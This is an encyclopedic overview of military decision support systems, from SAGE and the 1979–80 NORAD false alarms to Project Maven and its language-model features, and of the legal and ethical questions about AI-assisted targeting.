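# Decision support systems in military command: history, design and the ethics of AI targeting advice

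## What a military decision support system is and where it fits in targeting

A military decision support system is software that organises information, ranks options or recommends actions, and leaves the decision to a person. Armed forces have used such software for decades to schedule repairs, watch for incoming aircraft and plan attacks. Many newer systems depend on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. AI decision support became widely known through reports that Israel had used it in Gaza and that both sides had used it in the war in Ukraine. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting and command platform, is also a system of this kind.

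In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Arthur Holland Michel likens decision support systems to navigation apps, which propose a route and warn of traffic jams. Holland Michel holds that a decision is always a human act, even when the human does exactly what the software proposed. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang use the term "decision support system" but distrust it, because words like "support" and "assist" presuppose that the software strengthens a person's judgement, when in many instances it appears to weaken it. The two positions are compatible, since a person can make a decision while using very little judgement.

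### What the software does

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) separate three functions: describing a situation, predicting what will happen and recommending what to do. Ranking is worth treating as a fourth, because an ordered list steers attention even when it contains no advice.

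A decision support system describes a situation when it labels a shape in a drone image as an armoured vehicle, or puts known enemy positions on a map. It predicts when it estimates a convoy's destination from its size, direction and speed, or the likelihood that a man is a fighter from the people he associates with. It recommends when it proposes an action, such as an artillery strike, or a course of action, which is a plan stating which forces do what, when and with what means. It ranks when it puts two hundred possible targets in order, and an officer with time to review twenty will probably never look at the rest.

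The functions differ in how easily a user can check them. An officer can compare a label with the picture but can't see a person's allegiance in a photograph. A recommendation also rests on assumptions about what the commander wants and which risks are worth taking. One output often combines several functions. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports, with 85% confidence, that a vehicle is an enemy tank posing a threat, and adds that long-range artillery is the best response. That message contains four claims (the vehicle is a tank, it belongs to the enemy, it is a threat, and artillery is the best response), and the confidence figure applies only to the prediction.

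Some decision support systems do not need machine learning. A program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed applies a fixed formula, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Machine learning works better for problems that nobody can reduce to a formula, but its outputs are somewhat less predictable and often opaque, meaning that users cannot learn why the system gave a particular output.

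### The difference from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun argue that it differs from a decision support system mainly in what happens after an error. If an autonomous weapon's software mistakes a farmer's lorry for a military one (a false positive), the weapon will attack the lorry unless something stops it. If a decision support system makes the same mistake, the lorry is attacked only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

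Designers and commanders limit an autonomous weapon before they release it by restricting the kinds of target, the area and the duration, and they may keep a way to switch it off. The safety of decision support depends instead on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore its output. Autonomous weapons also operate only at the moment of attack, whereas staff can use decision support to compile target lists, choose weapons, track a target or assess the damage.

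The boundary is less firm than these definitions suggest, because the same equipment can fall on either side of it depending on a setting. SIPRI cites the American Patriot air defence system. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently.

Quick approval can have a similar effect without anyone changing a setting. An operator who has a few seconds, no other source of information and a long queue of recommendations will rarely catch a false positive. The operator formally approves the strikes, but they are much the same as they would have been without approval. Blanchard and Bruun call such a system a de facto autonomous weapon. Holland Michel describes another way this can happen, in which one program merges several steps that people used to take separately and the user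 can only accept or reject the finished plan. An official therefore learns little from knowing that a human approves the strikes. It matters more whether that person has time, independent evidence and real freedom to refuse.

The distinction between decision support systems and autonomous weapons matters to diplomats because the longest-running talks concern autonomous weapons. States met in Geneva in November 2026 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and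 Russian opposition. Even a successful treaty might not apply to decision support systems if it covered only weapons that attack without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to these systems in 2025. They set out three options for governments: adding the systems to the existing talks, starting a separate process, or taking no specific approach. They asked states to consider whether a separate process is needed.

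### Three duties in the law of war

Suppose intelligence staff suspect that a warehouse beside a railway siding holds shells for enemy artillery. A block of flats stands across the road, and a clinic is two streets away. Before anyone attacks the warehouse, the law of war imposes several duties, three of which come up constantly in arguments about targeting software. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets them out for the alliance's commanders.

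Distinction means attacking only military targets, never civilians or civilian objects. The army may treat the warehouse as a military target if it holds shells, but not if it holds the town's grain, whatever label the software has attached to it. Allies disagree about how to treat doubtful cases. NATO's doctrine presumes that an object normally devoted to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States recorded a reservation when NATO issued the text, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that applying one could demand more certainty than combat allows. An analyst in a coalition would need to know which rule governed the operation before deciding how much evidence was enough.

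Proportionality prohibits an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the harm against the advantage. Destroying the main shell store for a whole front might justify some risk to the people in the flats, but destroying a dozen crates would justify far less.

The duty of precautions requires an attacker to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. The staff might look for a second source confirming the shells, choose a smaller bomb, or strike at night when the railway workers have gone home. If a passenger train pulls into the siding, the crew should suspend the attack. NATO defines "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available.

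People are responsible for all three duties. The ICRC accepts that planners may use computer analysis to meet them, but says commanders must still assess information from all available sources. It adds that someone who relies solely on one system's output to judge whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to have met that requirement.

### One target through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle begins with a commander's aims, moves through finding, checking, approving and striking a target, and ends with assessing the result. NATO and the United States both divide it into six phases, which can overlap and repeat.

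Targeting begins with the commander, who in this example wants to reduce enemy shelling within two weeks. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the broad sets of targets that commanders may pursue, including ammunition supply. The commander adds priorities and restrictions. Blanchard and Bruun consider AI use at this level more an aspiration than a reality, although wargaming software may indirectly influence a commander's aims.

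In the second phase, target development, an intelligence analyst notices lorries arriving at the warehouse after dark. Software may have flagged the pattern. The analyst records what the building is, where it stands, what it does for the enemy and why it matters, then submits a target nomination, a proposal to consider a particular person, object or place for attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out American targeting doctrine, allows a commander to ask the intelligence agencies to vet a nomination that carries a high risk of mistaken identity. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not vet every target, so outside analysts may not have reviewed a given American target file.

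The next step is validation. In NATO, the commander or a delegate chairs the validation board, and operations, intelligence and legal staff support it. The legal adviser checks the warehouse against the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a force may use its weapons) and can ask for more intelligence. The board may clear the warehouse for a target list or put it on a restricted list with conditions, such as no attacks in daylight. The clinic belongs on a separate no-strike list of protected places.

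A targeting officer then works out which part of the building to hit, with what weapon, from which direction and at what hour. Trained analysts produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm the strike will do to civilians and civilian objects, using computer models for much of the arithmetic. The officer may find that a weapon able to destroy the shells would also bring down the flats, and look for a different weapon.

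The commander now receives a draft list with the warehouse on it, ranked against other targets, and may approve, reject or change the list. A legal adviser advises the commander, who remains responsible for the decision. NATO describes its collateral damage method as an aid to the commander's judgement that must not replace it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out authorising a strike with potential civilian casualties solely through a "mechanistic or numeric process". NATO also requires staff to keep formal records of decisions and advice, especially at target development and at the commander's decision, and an investigator will later have to work from those records.

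In the fifth phase, the unit that will carry out the strike plans its mission, confirms the target's identity again and watches for changes. In the last phase, after the strike, analysts judge whether it achieved its purpose and what else it damaged, then recommend attacking again or removing the warehouse from the list. NATO includes civilian casualty tracking in this phase.

By the time the commander sees the warehouse, many people and programs have shaped the choice. Suppose a mapping tool had placed the clinic half a kilometre from its true position. The damage estimate would be wrong, the targeting officer would use it to choose a weapon, and the commander could read the whole file carefully and still approve the wrong strike. Holland Michel calls this a cascading error. Such errors are a reason to examine software used early in the cycle as closely as software used just before an attack.

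### Planned strikes and targets that appear suddenly

The warehouse is an example of deliberate targeting, in which staff develop a known target in advance and either schedule the attack or hold it ready. Dynamic targeting, usually done within the current 24 hours, deals with targets that the current plan did not select for attack. An example is a rocket launcher that drives out of a nearby wood while a drone is watching the warehouse.

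American forces handle the launcher in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor detects it, others confirm its identity and exact position, and someone keeps it in view. In the "target" step, staff check it against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain a decision. The unit then fires and assesses the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to both kinds of targeting, but concede that staff may know less about a sudden target before they strike it. A single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can complete most of the steps alone, with a much shorter approval process.

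The categories can mix, since staff may plan an attack on a launcher they know exists and then wait for it to appear. A commander can also designate targets as time-sensitive, which means accepting a higher risk in advance and delegating authority to subordinates so that they can act quickly. Much of the deliberation then takes place before anyone has seen the particular launcher or the street where it is parked.

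### Why armed forces want these systems

Drones, satellites and intercepted communications produce more material than analysts can review. A tool that filters it may help someone notice a relevant fact they would otherwise have missed, such as that a building is full of civilians. Air defence crews have a simpler version of the same problem because a handful of people cannot watch the whole sky.

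Speed is the other attraction, since a launcher that has fired will soon move. Holland Michel cites a 2003 study by Rasch, Kott and Forbus in which a planning tool cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes, and reports estimates that hours of searching for and analysing targets could shrink to minutes. Advocates also expect the systems to help tired or stressed staff make more consistent decisions. The ICRC argues, however, that slowing down, which soldiers call tactical patience, is a recognised way to reduce civilian casualties. Whether the saved time protects civilians depends on whether staff use it to check each target more thoroughly or to approve more targets.

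The ethical problems arise at different points in the targeting cycle. Old or unrepresentative data can put the wrong building or person on a list, and someone can come under suspicion because their habits statistically resemble those of known fighters. Officers under pressure may show automation bias, relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, or may have to judge advice without being able to find out the reasons for it. Responsibility can be hard to trace when programmers, analysts and commanders have each contributed to a decision. After a strike, a force may not learn whom it has killed if it attacks faster than it can investigate.

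## How the systems developed, from air defence computers to Project Maven

Staff once did every job in the targeting cycle with telephones, paper maps and grease pencils. In the 1950s armed forces began automating some of those jobs, starting with plotting aircraft, because a computer could follow hundreds of them faster than a roomful of people. Later systems were used for jobs in which mistakes are harder to notice, such as inferring the presence of a lorry convoy from ground vibrations or a weapon from a few pixels of video.

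### SAGE and the tracking of bombers

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the US Air Force feared raids by more bombers than its radar crews could follow by hand. A committee under the physicist George Valley proposed sending radar data straight to a central computer. This led to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, whose first sector began operating in 1958. According to *The SAGE Story*, a history by MITRE, the company that engineered the system, SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project. The Federation of American Scientists lists the work the computers took over as observing, plotting, transmitting information and assigning targets to weapons.

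Each sector had a direction centre, a windowless concrete building with two identical computers, one on standby. *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three of the system's engineers, describes how it worked. Radars sent digital messages down telephone lines, and the computer converted the positions in them to one set of map coordinates. When successive echoes formed a consistent path, the system started a track. If the aircraft still needed identifying, the computer labelled it "Pending", according to an article in *Canadian Aviation*. The computer kept updating the aircraft's position and speed, predicted where a fighter or missile could meet it, and sent guidance to the weapon. Steering instructions took a few seconds to pass through the system, while other new data could take minutes.

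Officers still decided whether an aircraft was hostile and whether to commit a weapon against it. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, flight plans helped them judge whether it was hostile, and they gave each aircraft an identification number using a light gun, a pointing device held against the screen. But the computer shaped what they saw. It filtered the picture separately for more than a hundred people and could force an urgent display onto someone's screen. When it rejected an operator's instruction, it showed the reason on a small second screen.

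SAGE never faced a real attack, so nobody knows how well it would have performed. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019) reports that the Air Force planned 46 direction centres in 1955, built 22 (MITRE counts 24) and began closing them before it finished the network. By then the main threat came from missiles, which SAGE could not stop, and its above-ground buildings were vulnerable to them. Volmar quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who wrote in *The Closed World* (1996) that SAGE "would not have worked" because it was easy to jam, and that fudged tests had hidden its flaws. Defenders reply that the project trained a generation of programmers and led to airline booking systems and modern air traffic control. Volmar accepts much of that, but points out that nobody could have promised those benefits in advance and that they do not show whether the computer did the job the Air Force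 bought it for.

Ed Thelen's *Stories about SAGE* includes veterans' memories of how the air defences were tested. Gary Odle, who directed fighters from the Duluth centre in the 1970s, recalled exercises in which American bombers, playing the enemy, flew high and slow through the middle of the radar coverage. The defenders scored about 99% "kills" and their commanders praised them. Joe Romito, who served in an Army missile brigade in San Francisco from 1968 to 1970, answered that these exercises mainly tested the Army's missiles, and that the bombers jammed the radars as hard as they could. He remembered the missile units stopping a third of the attackers at best. Both men wrote decades later, about different years and different weapons, but their accounts suggest that the score depended heavily on how the attackers agreed to fly.

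A fighter pilot in the same collection describes a more useful kind of test. When the pilot followed the computer's steering signals, the aircraft overshot every turn by six to eight miles, and each correction caused another overshoot. On the ground, the pilot, a controller and several programmers worked out that the program did not allow for the distance an aircraft needs to turn. The steering became reliable after years of such work and a replacement data link.

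### One standard computer for every headquarters

In the early 1960s the Pentagon began connecting its warning sensors, headquarters and forces through the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, known as WWMCCS or "Wimex". The system mostly moved and displayed information. Standard equipment appealed to commanders because it let distant headquarters exchange data and share software.

One of its users was NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff directed it to use standard WWMCCS computers, over its protests. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government programmes for Congress, reported in *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981) that the standard software was not designed to respond in real time, and that NORAD spent nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of its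 software resources, on making it do so. NORAD also postponed 49 warning requirements because the machines lacked capacity, and it tracked most of the 4,000 or so objects in space with less accurate formulas than it had planned. GAO noted elsewhere that the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979.

*U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'* (1981), an article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, reports that auditors found the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS) tended to fail in crises, because message traffic peaked then. The auditors gave few details. If they were right, commanders could learn little from the system's performance on quiet days about how it would work in a crisis.

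### The false warnings of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack because simulated data from a software test had entered the live warning computers. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of funds. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

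Officers began to notice inconsistencies within about a minute. According to an official account published by the National Security Archive, the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none. The satellites showed no launches either. The false data ran for three minutes, and NORAD concluded that no attack was under way eight minutes after the data first appeared, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that engineers could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force then paid $16 million for a separate test site.

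A faulty chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD continuously sent a message to other command posts to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described what followed to President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). A screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles and soon afterwards 200. In less than two minutes the command had ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first reading, the same screen showed 2,020 missiles. The display at the Pentagon's command centre had shown nothing until then, but it later showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 that had supposedly already landed.

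NORAD's own officers never saw these numbers, because data reached their screens by another route and they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives three reasons why the duty officers disbelieved the warning within minutes: no satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts had different figures. The officers also had practice, having held 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 about signals that turned out to be harmless or resulted from changes to the sensors.

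Their judgement did not immediately stop the procedures the alarm had triggered. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the emergency conference required it. Three days later, engineers ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning reappeared, a software patch failed to catch it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

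Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. They were less sure the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that more nervous officers might have launched the bombers if the alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Both readings fit the evidence, because the June alarms tested the staff in peacetime with their sensors intact. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one.

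The repairs mostly gave people better information. NORAD changed the line check so that it no longer resembled an attack warning and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's figures had to be compared with the direct sensor data before the crews were alerted. Other weaknesses lasted longer, and GAO (1985) testified that the warning system still used incompatible computers.

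### Igloo White and the lorries in Laos

In an operation called Igloo White, which ran from the winter of 1967–68 until 1973, American aircraft dropped thousands of microphones and seismic detectors into the jungle along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. Computers and analysts there used the order in which the sensors responded to work out a convoy's speed and direction, and predicted where it would be when the bombers arrived. Unlike the duty officers in 1980, who could compare a doubtful number with radar, the bomber crews often had little to check the computers' output against. They often attacked the predicted coordinates at night without seeing a lorry.

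A radar echo told SAGE's operators that something was in the air, and they then had to find out whose it was. The analysts reading the ground sensors had to infer a target's existence as well as its identity, because a vibration might come from a lorry, a bulldozer or a bomb. Paul Edwards writes that North Vietnamese troops fooled the sensors with recordings of engines and with bags of urine, which set off detectors designed to smell people. Volmar found factual errors in Edwards's account of other systems, so the more colourful details deserve some caution, but anyone who could imitate the signal could attract the bombs.

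The wrecked lorries were also hard to count, so aircrews judged their success largely from fires and explosions they saw from the air. The Air Force claimed more than 20,000 lorries destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1970–71. Senate staff reported in 1971 that the previous year's claims exceeded the number of lorries the American embassy believed to exist in all of North Vietnam. The operation probably slowed the traffic and forced North Vietnam to spend labour on repairs and air defence, but nobody could tell from the claimed totals how large these effects were.

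### Planning tools in the 1980s and 1990s

In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing programme, which paid for software at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii to advise commanders about their own forces. One tool monitored the readiness of ships and suggested a replacement when a ship dropped out of a plan. Programmers wrote its rules after interviewing experienced officers, so an officer who disagreed with a suggestion could, in principle, look up the rule behind it.

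The best-known planning tool of the period was DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which American planners used in the 1990–91 Gulf crisis to move forces to Saudi Arabia. A deployment plan listed each unit's equipment, departure point and required arrival date. Changing one entry could leave another unit waiting at a port for a ship that had already sailed. DART let planners edit the list, simulate the movement with the available ships and aircraft, find where the plan failed, and revise it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, say that it handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo and produced in hours a plan that would once have taken weeks.

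DARPA said that DART alone had more than repaid the agency's thirty years of investment in AI. This was DARPA's own estimate, and it depended on putting a price on time saved in an emergency. Still, the claim that DART helped is easier to believe than the lorry counts from Laos, because logisticians soon learn whether a tank has reached the right port. They can also correct most mistakes by sending another ship. Crews using air defence weapons of the same era could not reverse their mistakes, which included shooting down an airliner with the Navy's Aegis system in 1988 and allied aircraft with the Army's Patriot in 2003.

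### Project Maven

In April 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven to relieve overloaded analysts by using software to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. The project initially supported the campaign against Islamic State. Its contractors trained the software on images that people had labelled, and the first versions reached units in the field before the end of the year.

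Google was one of the contractors on Project Maven. After journalists revealed its role in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war". Google answered that the software flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only. The employees feared that the same technology would help the military choose whom to kill. They and the company disagreed about whether someone who labels an image takes part in an attack that may follow from it. This is hard to settle by looking at the software alone, because an analyst can use the same label to avoid a house or to nominate it as a target. In June 2018 Google said that it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025.

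Maven continued without Google. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, became its most important supplier and built the Maven Smart System, which combines the labelled images with other intelligence on a shared map. In 2022 the Pentagon was dividing Maven among different offices, and an official complained that Congress was holding up the transfer (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). Two years later Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

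In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the Maven Smart System contract to more than $1 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A programme of record has its own place in the long-term budget and no longer depends on experimental funding. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, a period that included Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

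The system has also spread well beyond targeting and now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Jane Edwards, 2026), an article about the Pentagon's chief AI officer. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its licence on 1 October. The service also opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The total number of users is therefore a poor guide to how many people handle targets, since a budget clerk and a targeting officer may each count as one.

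Stanley credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Epic Fury, an average of about 340 a day. These figures measure pace, but to judge the quality of the targeting, an outsider would also need to know how many target nominations staff rejected, how long they spent on each, and how many strikes hit something other than what the target file described.

### Ukraine and China

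Ukraine's Delta grew out of the work of volunteers who began building software for the army after Russia's first invasion in 2014. It puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared digital map, which units can open on laptops and tablets. In August 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced that it had extended Delta to every level of the armed forces. The ministry says that Avengers, an AI tool connected to Delta's video streams, detects about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That figure probably includes many repeat sightings, because several drones can film the same tank on several days. Units also upload video of their strikes to Delta, and officials who verify the results award points that the units can exchange for new drones. This gives Ukraine unusually detailed records of its strikes and gives crews a reason to prefer targets that earn points.

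China's programmes are harder to assess because most of the evidence comes from procurement notices and research papers, and a purchase does not prove that a system works. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found young private companies among the suppliers alongside the large state-owned arms makers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that they said would take human planners 48 hours. The comparison covers only speed, so it is unclear whether an experienced commander would have agreed with the assessments. Chinese military media are also following the American programme. *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an article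 on the Chinese military's news site 中国军网, presents Maven as a driver of "intelligent transformation" in the US armed forces.

### What recurs across the decades

Armed forces and developers have tended to promote these systems by their output, such as bombers intercepted in an exercise, lorries destroyed, scenarios assessed or targets struck. The organisation that wanted the system has usually done the counting, often under conditions that suited it. A system can still be useful if its count is inflated, and SAGE's data link improved once pilots and programmers investigated its failures together. But a buyer who sees only totals cannot tell a system that finds more real targets from one that reports more targets of every kind, real and false.

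The systems have also moved from displaying information towards recommending action, though not steadily. SAGE was calculating interceptions in 1958, while WWMCCS, a later system, did little more than carry messages. SAGE could recommend action so early because geometry determines where a fighter can meet a bomber, and everyone could see whether the two had met. Igloo White and Maven applied computers to identifying objects, which relies on inference and can produce errors that go unnoticed. As Maven has grown from labelling video to supporting a whole targeting staff, those inferences have moved closer to the decision to attack.

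The false alarms of 1980 suggest a risk in the current enthusiasm for a single platform. Officers caught the error partly because separate equipment gave them conflicting information. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes Stanley as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems. Using fewer systems reduces retyping and the number of incompatible files, which were serious problems at NORAD. It can also mean that every headquarters sees the same mistake, unless someone has separate access to the original sensor data and time to check it.

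## How a system turns sensor data into a recommendation

The Maven Smart System collects data from sensors and databases, marks possible targets on a map, and helps staff choose a weapon, send the order and check the result. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Pentagon and Palantir documents and demonstrations, which show it working as intended. They give enough detail to follow one detection through the system. Suppose a drone is watching the ammunition warehouse described earlier when a rocket launcher drives out of a nearby wood.

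### From the sensor to the map

The drone's video is one of many data sources. Maven Smart System drew on 179 of them at US Central Command in 2024 and has gained many more since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A targeting team may need drone video, satellite radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Many of these arrive in incompatible formats, and analysts used to carry information between systems by hand, sometimes on printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that gathering the data took 97% of the time and left 3% for analysis.

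Many sources can rest on a single observation. If an intelligence report repeats what an analyst saw in the drone video, the report adds no independent evidence.

Software then searches the images for objects, because there are too many images for people to review alone. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. The software uses convolutional neural networks, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. These networks pass small filters over a picture to pick out edges and textures, combine them into larger shapes, and calculate a score for each type of object in their training data. If the score for "launcher" is high enough, the software draws a box around the vehicle on the analyst's screen. A lower threshold detects more launchers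 parked under trees, but it also mislabels more timber lorries as launchers.

The score depends on how closely the scene resembles the training images. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the example of a network trained on European or winter images that then has to find tanks in a desert. According to Sandboxx, the software also distinguishes friendly forces, enemies and civilians. A camera can support those labels only indirectly, through markings, equipment or location.

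The next step is fusion, which means combining reports about the same object. Say a receiver has traced an enemy radio transmission to somewhere within 300 metres of the launcher. If the software attributes the transmission to the launcher, the map shows a launcher in contact with its headquarters, which strengthens the case for attacking the launcher. But if the radio belongs to a different vehicle behind the wood, the map is wrong even though the video and the intercept were both accurate.

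The shared map also shows friendly units and civilian populations. The system restricts the data each user sees according to their role and clearance (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*), so an allied officer and an American officer looking at the same wood may see different evidence.

### From the map to the strike

An analyst now checks the label on the launcher. In a demonstration in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, turned a detection into an entry in the targeting workflow with three clicks, according to the transcript in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*. The entry appeared on a board with columns for deliberate targets, dynamic targets, strikes in execution and completed strikes. In *Kill Chain*, Kevin Baker (2026) compares the board to project management software, in which cards move from left to right as work proceeds.

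After the label is confirmed, other staff still have to validate the target. A card in the right-hand columns may look as well checked after ten seconds of validation as after an hour.

The system also searches existing military databases for potential targets, before and during a war, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*. Such a target may come from a record that is years old rather than from a new detection, and analysts may not have looked at a recent image of it.

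Once staff have accepted the launcher as a target, software lists the aircraft, artillery and other assets that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and Flecto reports that the user in the demonstration could also rank them by available munitions. The top match in the demonstration could reach the target in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system can then propose a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

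After a person approves the strike, the system can send the target's details and the order to fire directly to the Army's artillery control software. This prevents typing errors, but it also means there is no clerk entering the coordinates who might notice that they are in the middle of a village. Baker writes that the package goes either to another officer for approval or straight to execution, depending on who is using the system. The number of people who must agree to a strike therefore depends partly on how the accounts are configured.

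Staff watch the result through the same feeds and store their damage assessment in the system. Stanley's demonstration ended with a target more than 95% destroyed and no collateral damage. Real assessments are rarely as clear, since a drone can film a burning launcher without showing who was behind the nearest wall. Klare reports that the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If so, a mistaken assessment may affect the next round of strikes.

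### What the language model adds

The software that finds vehicles, combines sensor reports and assesses damage is older than the system's language models. Palantir connects those models to the system through a product called AIP. Anthropic's Claude, which was added in late 2024, was the first of the models to run on classified networks. The Pentagon moved to replace it in 2026 after a dispute over the terms of use.

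A language model lets an analyst ask in ordinary English for every launcher seen near the railway this week, instead of setting filters on a map. CSIS describes tools that analyse uploaded documents, give assistants access to a headquarters' own information, and let staff build new functions without writing code. Another feature is a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*) that the system can also summarise large sets of intelligence reports and draft courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

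Accounts differ on how close the language model comes to choosing targets. Baker says it does not detect targets or match weapons to them, and Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that simplifies the operator's work. But Klare reports that commanders can use the combined system to list radars, missile batteries or senior officers and rank them by strategic importance.

Both descriptions can be accurate if the language model sorts records that other software and people have created. But if an officer asks for the ten most important radars, how the model ranks importance affects which ones the officer sees. A summary may also omit a report's warning that an informant is unreliable. The reader would have no reason to suspect this without opening the original, so a link to each underlying record is more useful than a well-written summary.

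### What the productivity figures measure

The best-known figures come from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise, according to the Pentagon. Soldiers and software developers practise finding, checking, prioritising and striking targets, starting with simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets.

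In the first round, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images and staff passed its position to a Marine missile unit. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in 2020 and less than one minute by 2024. Better image recognition probably accounts for only part of the improvement, and much of it seems to have come from eliminating waiting and copying. Stanley recalled that detections arrived in an operations centre full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides, and concluded that the real obstacle was how staff worked.

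Probasco reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The study drew on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024, a visit to a development exercise, and data from the corps. CSIS attributes the result to the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022.

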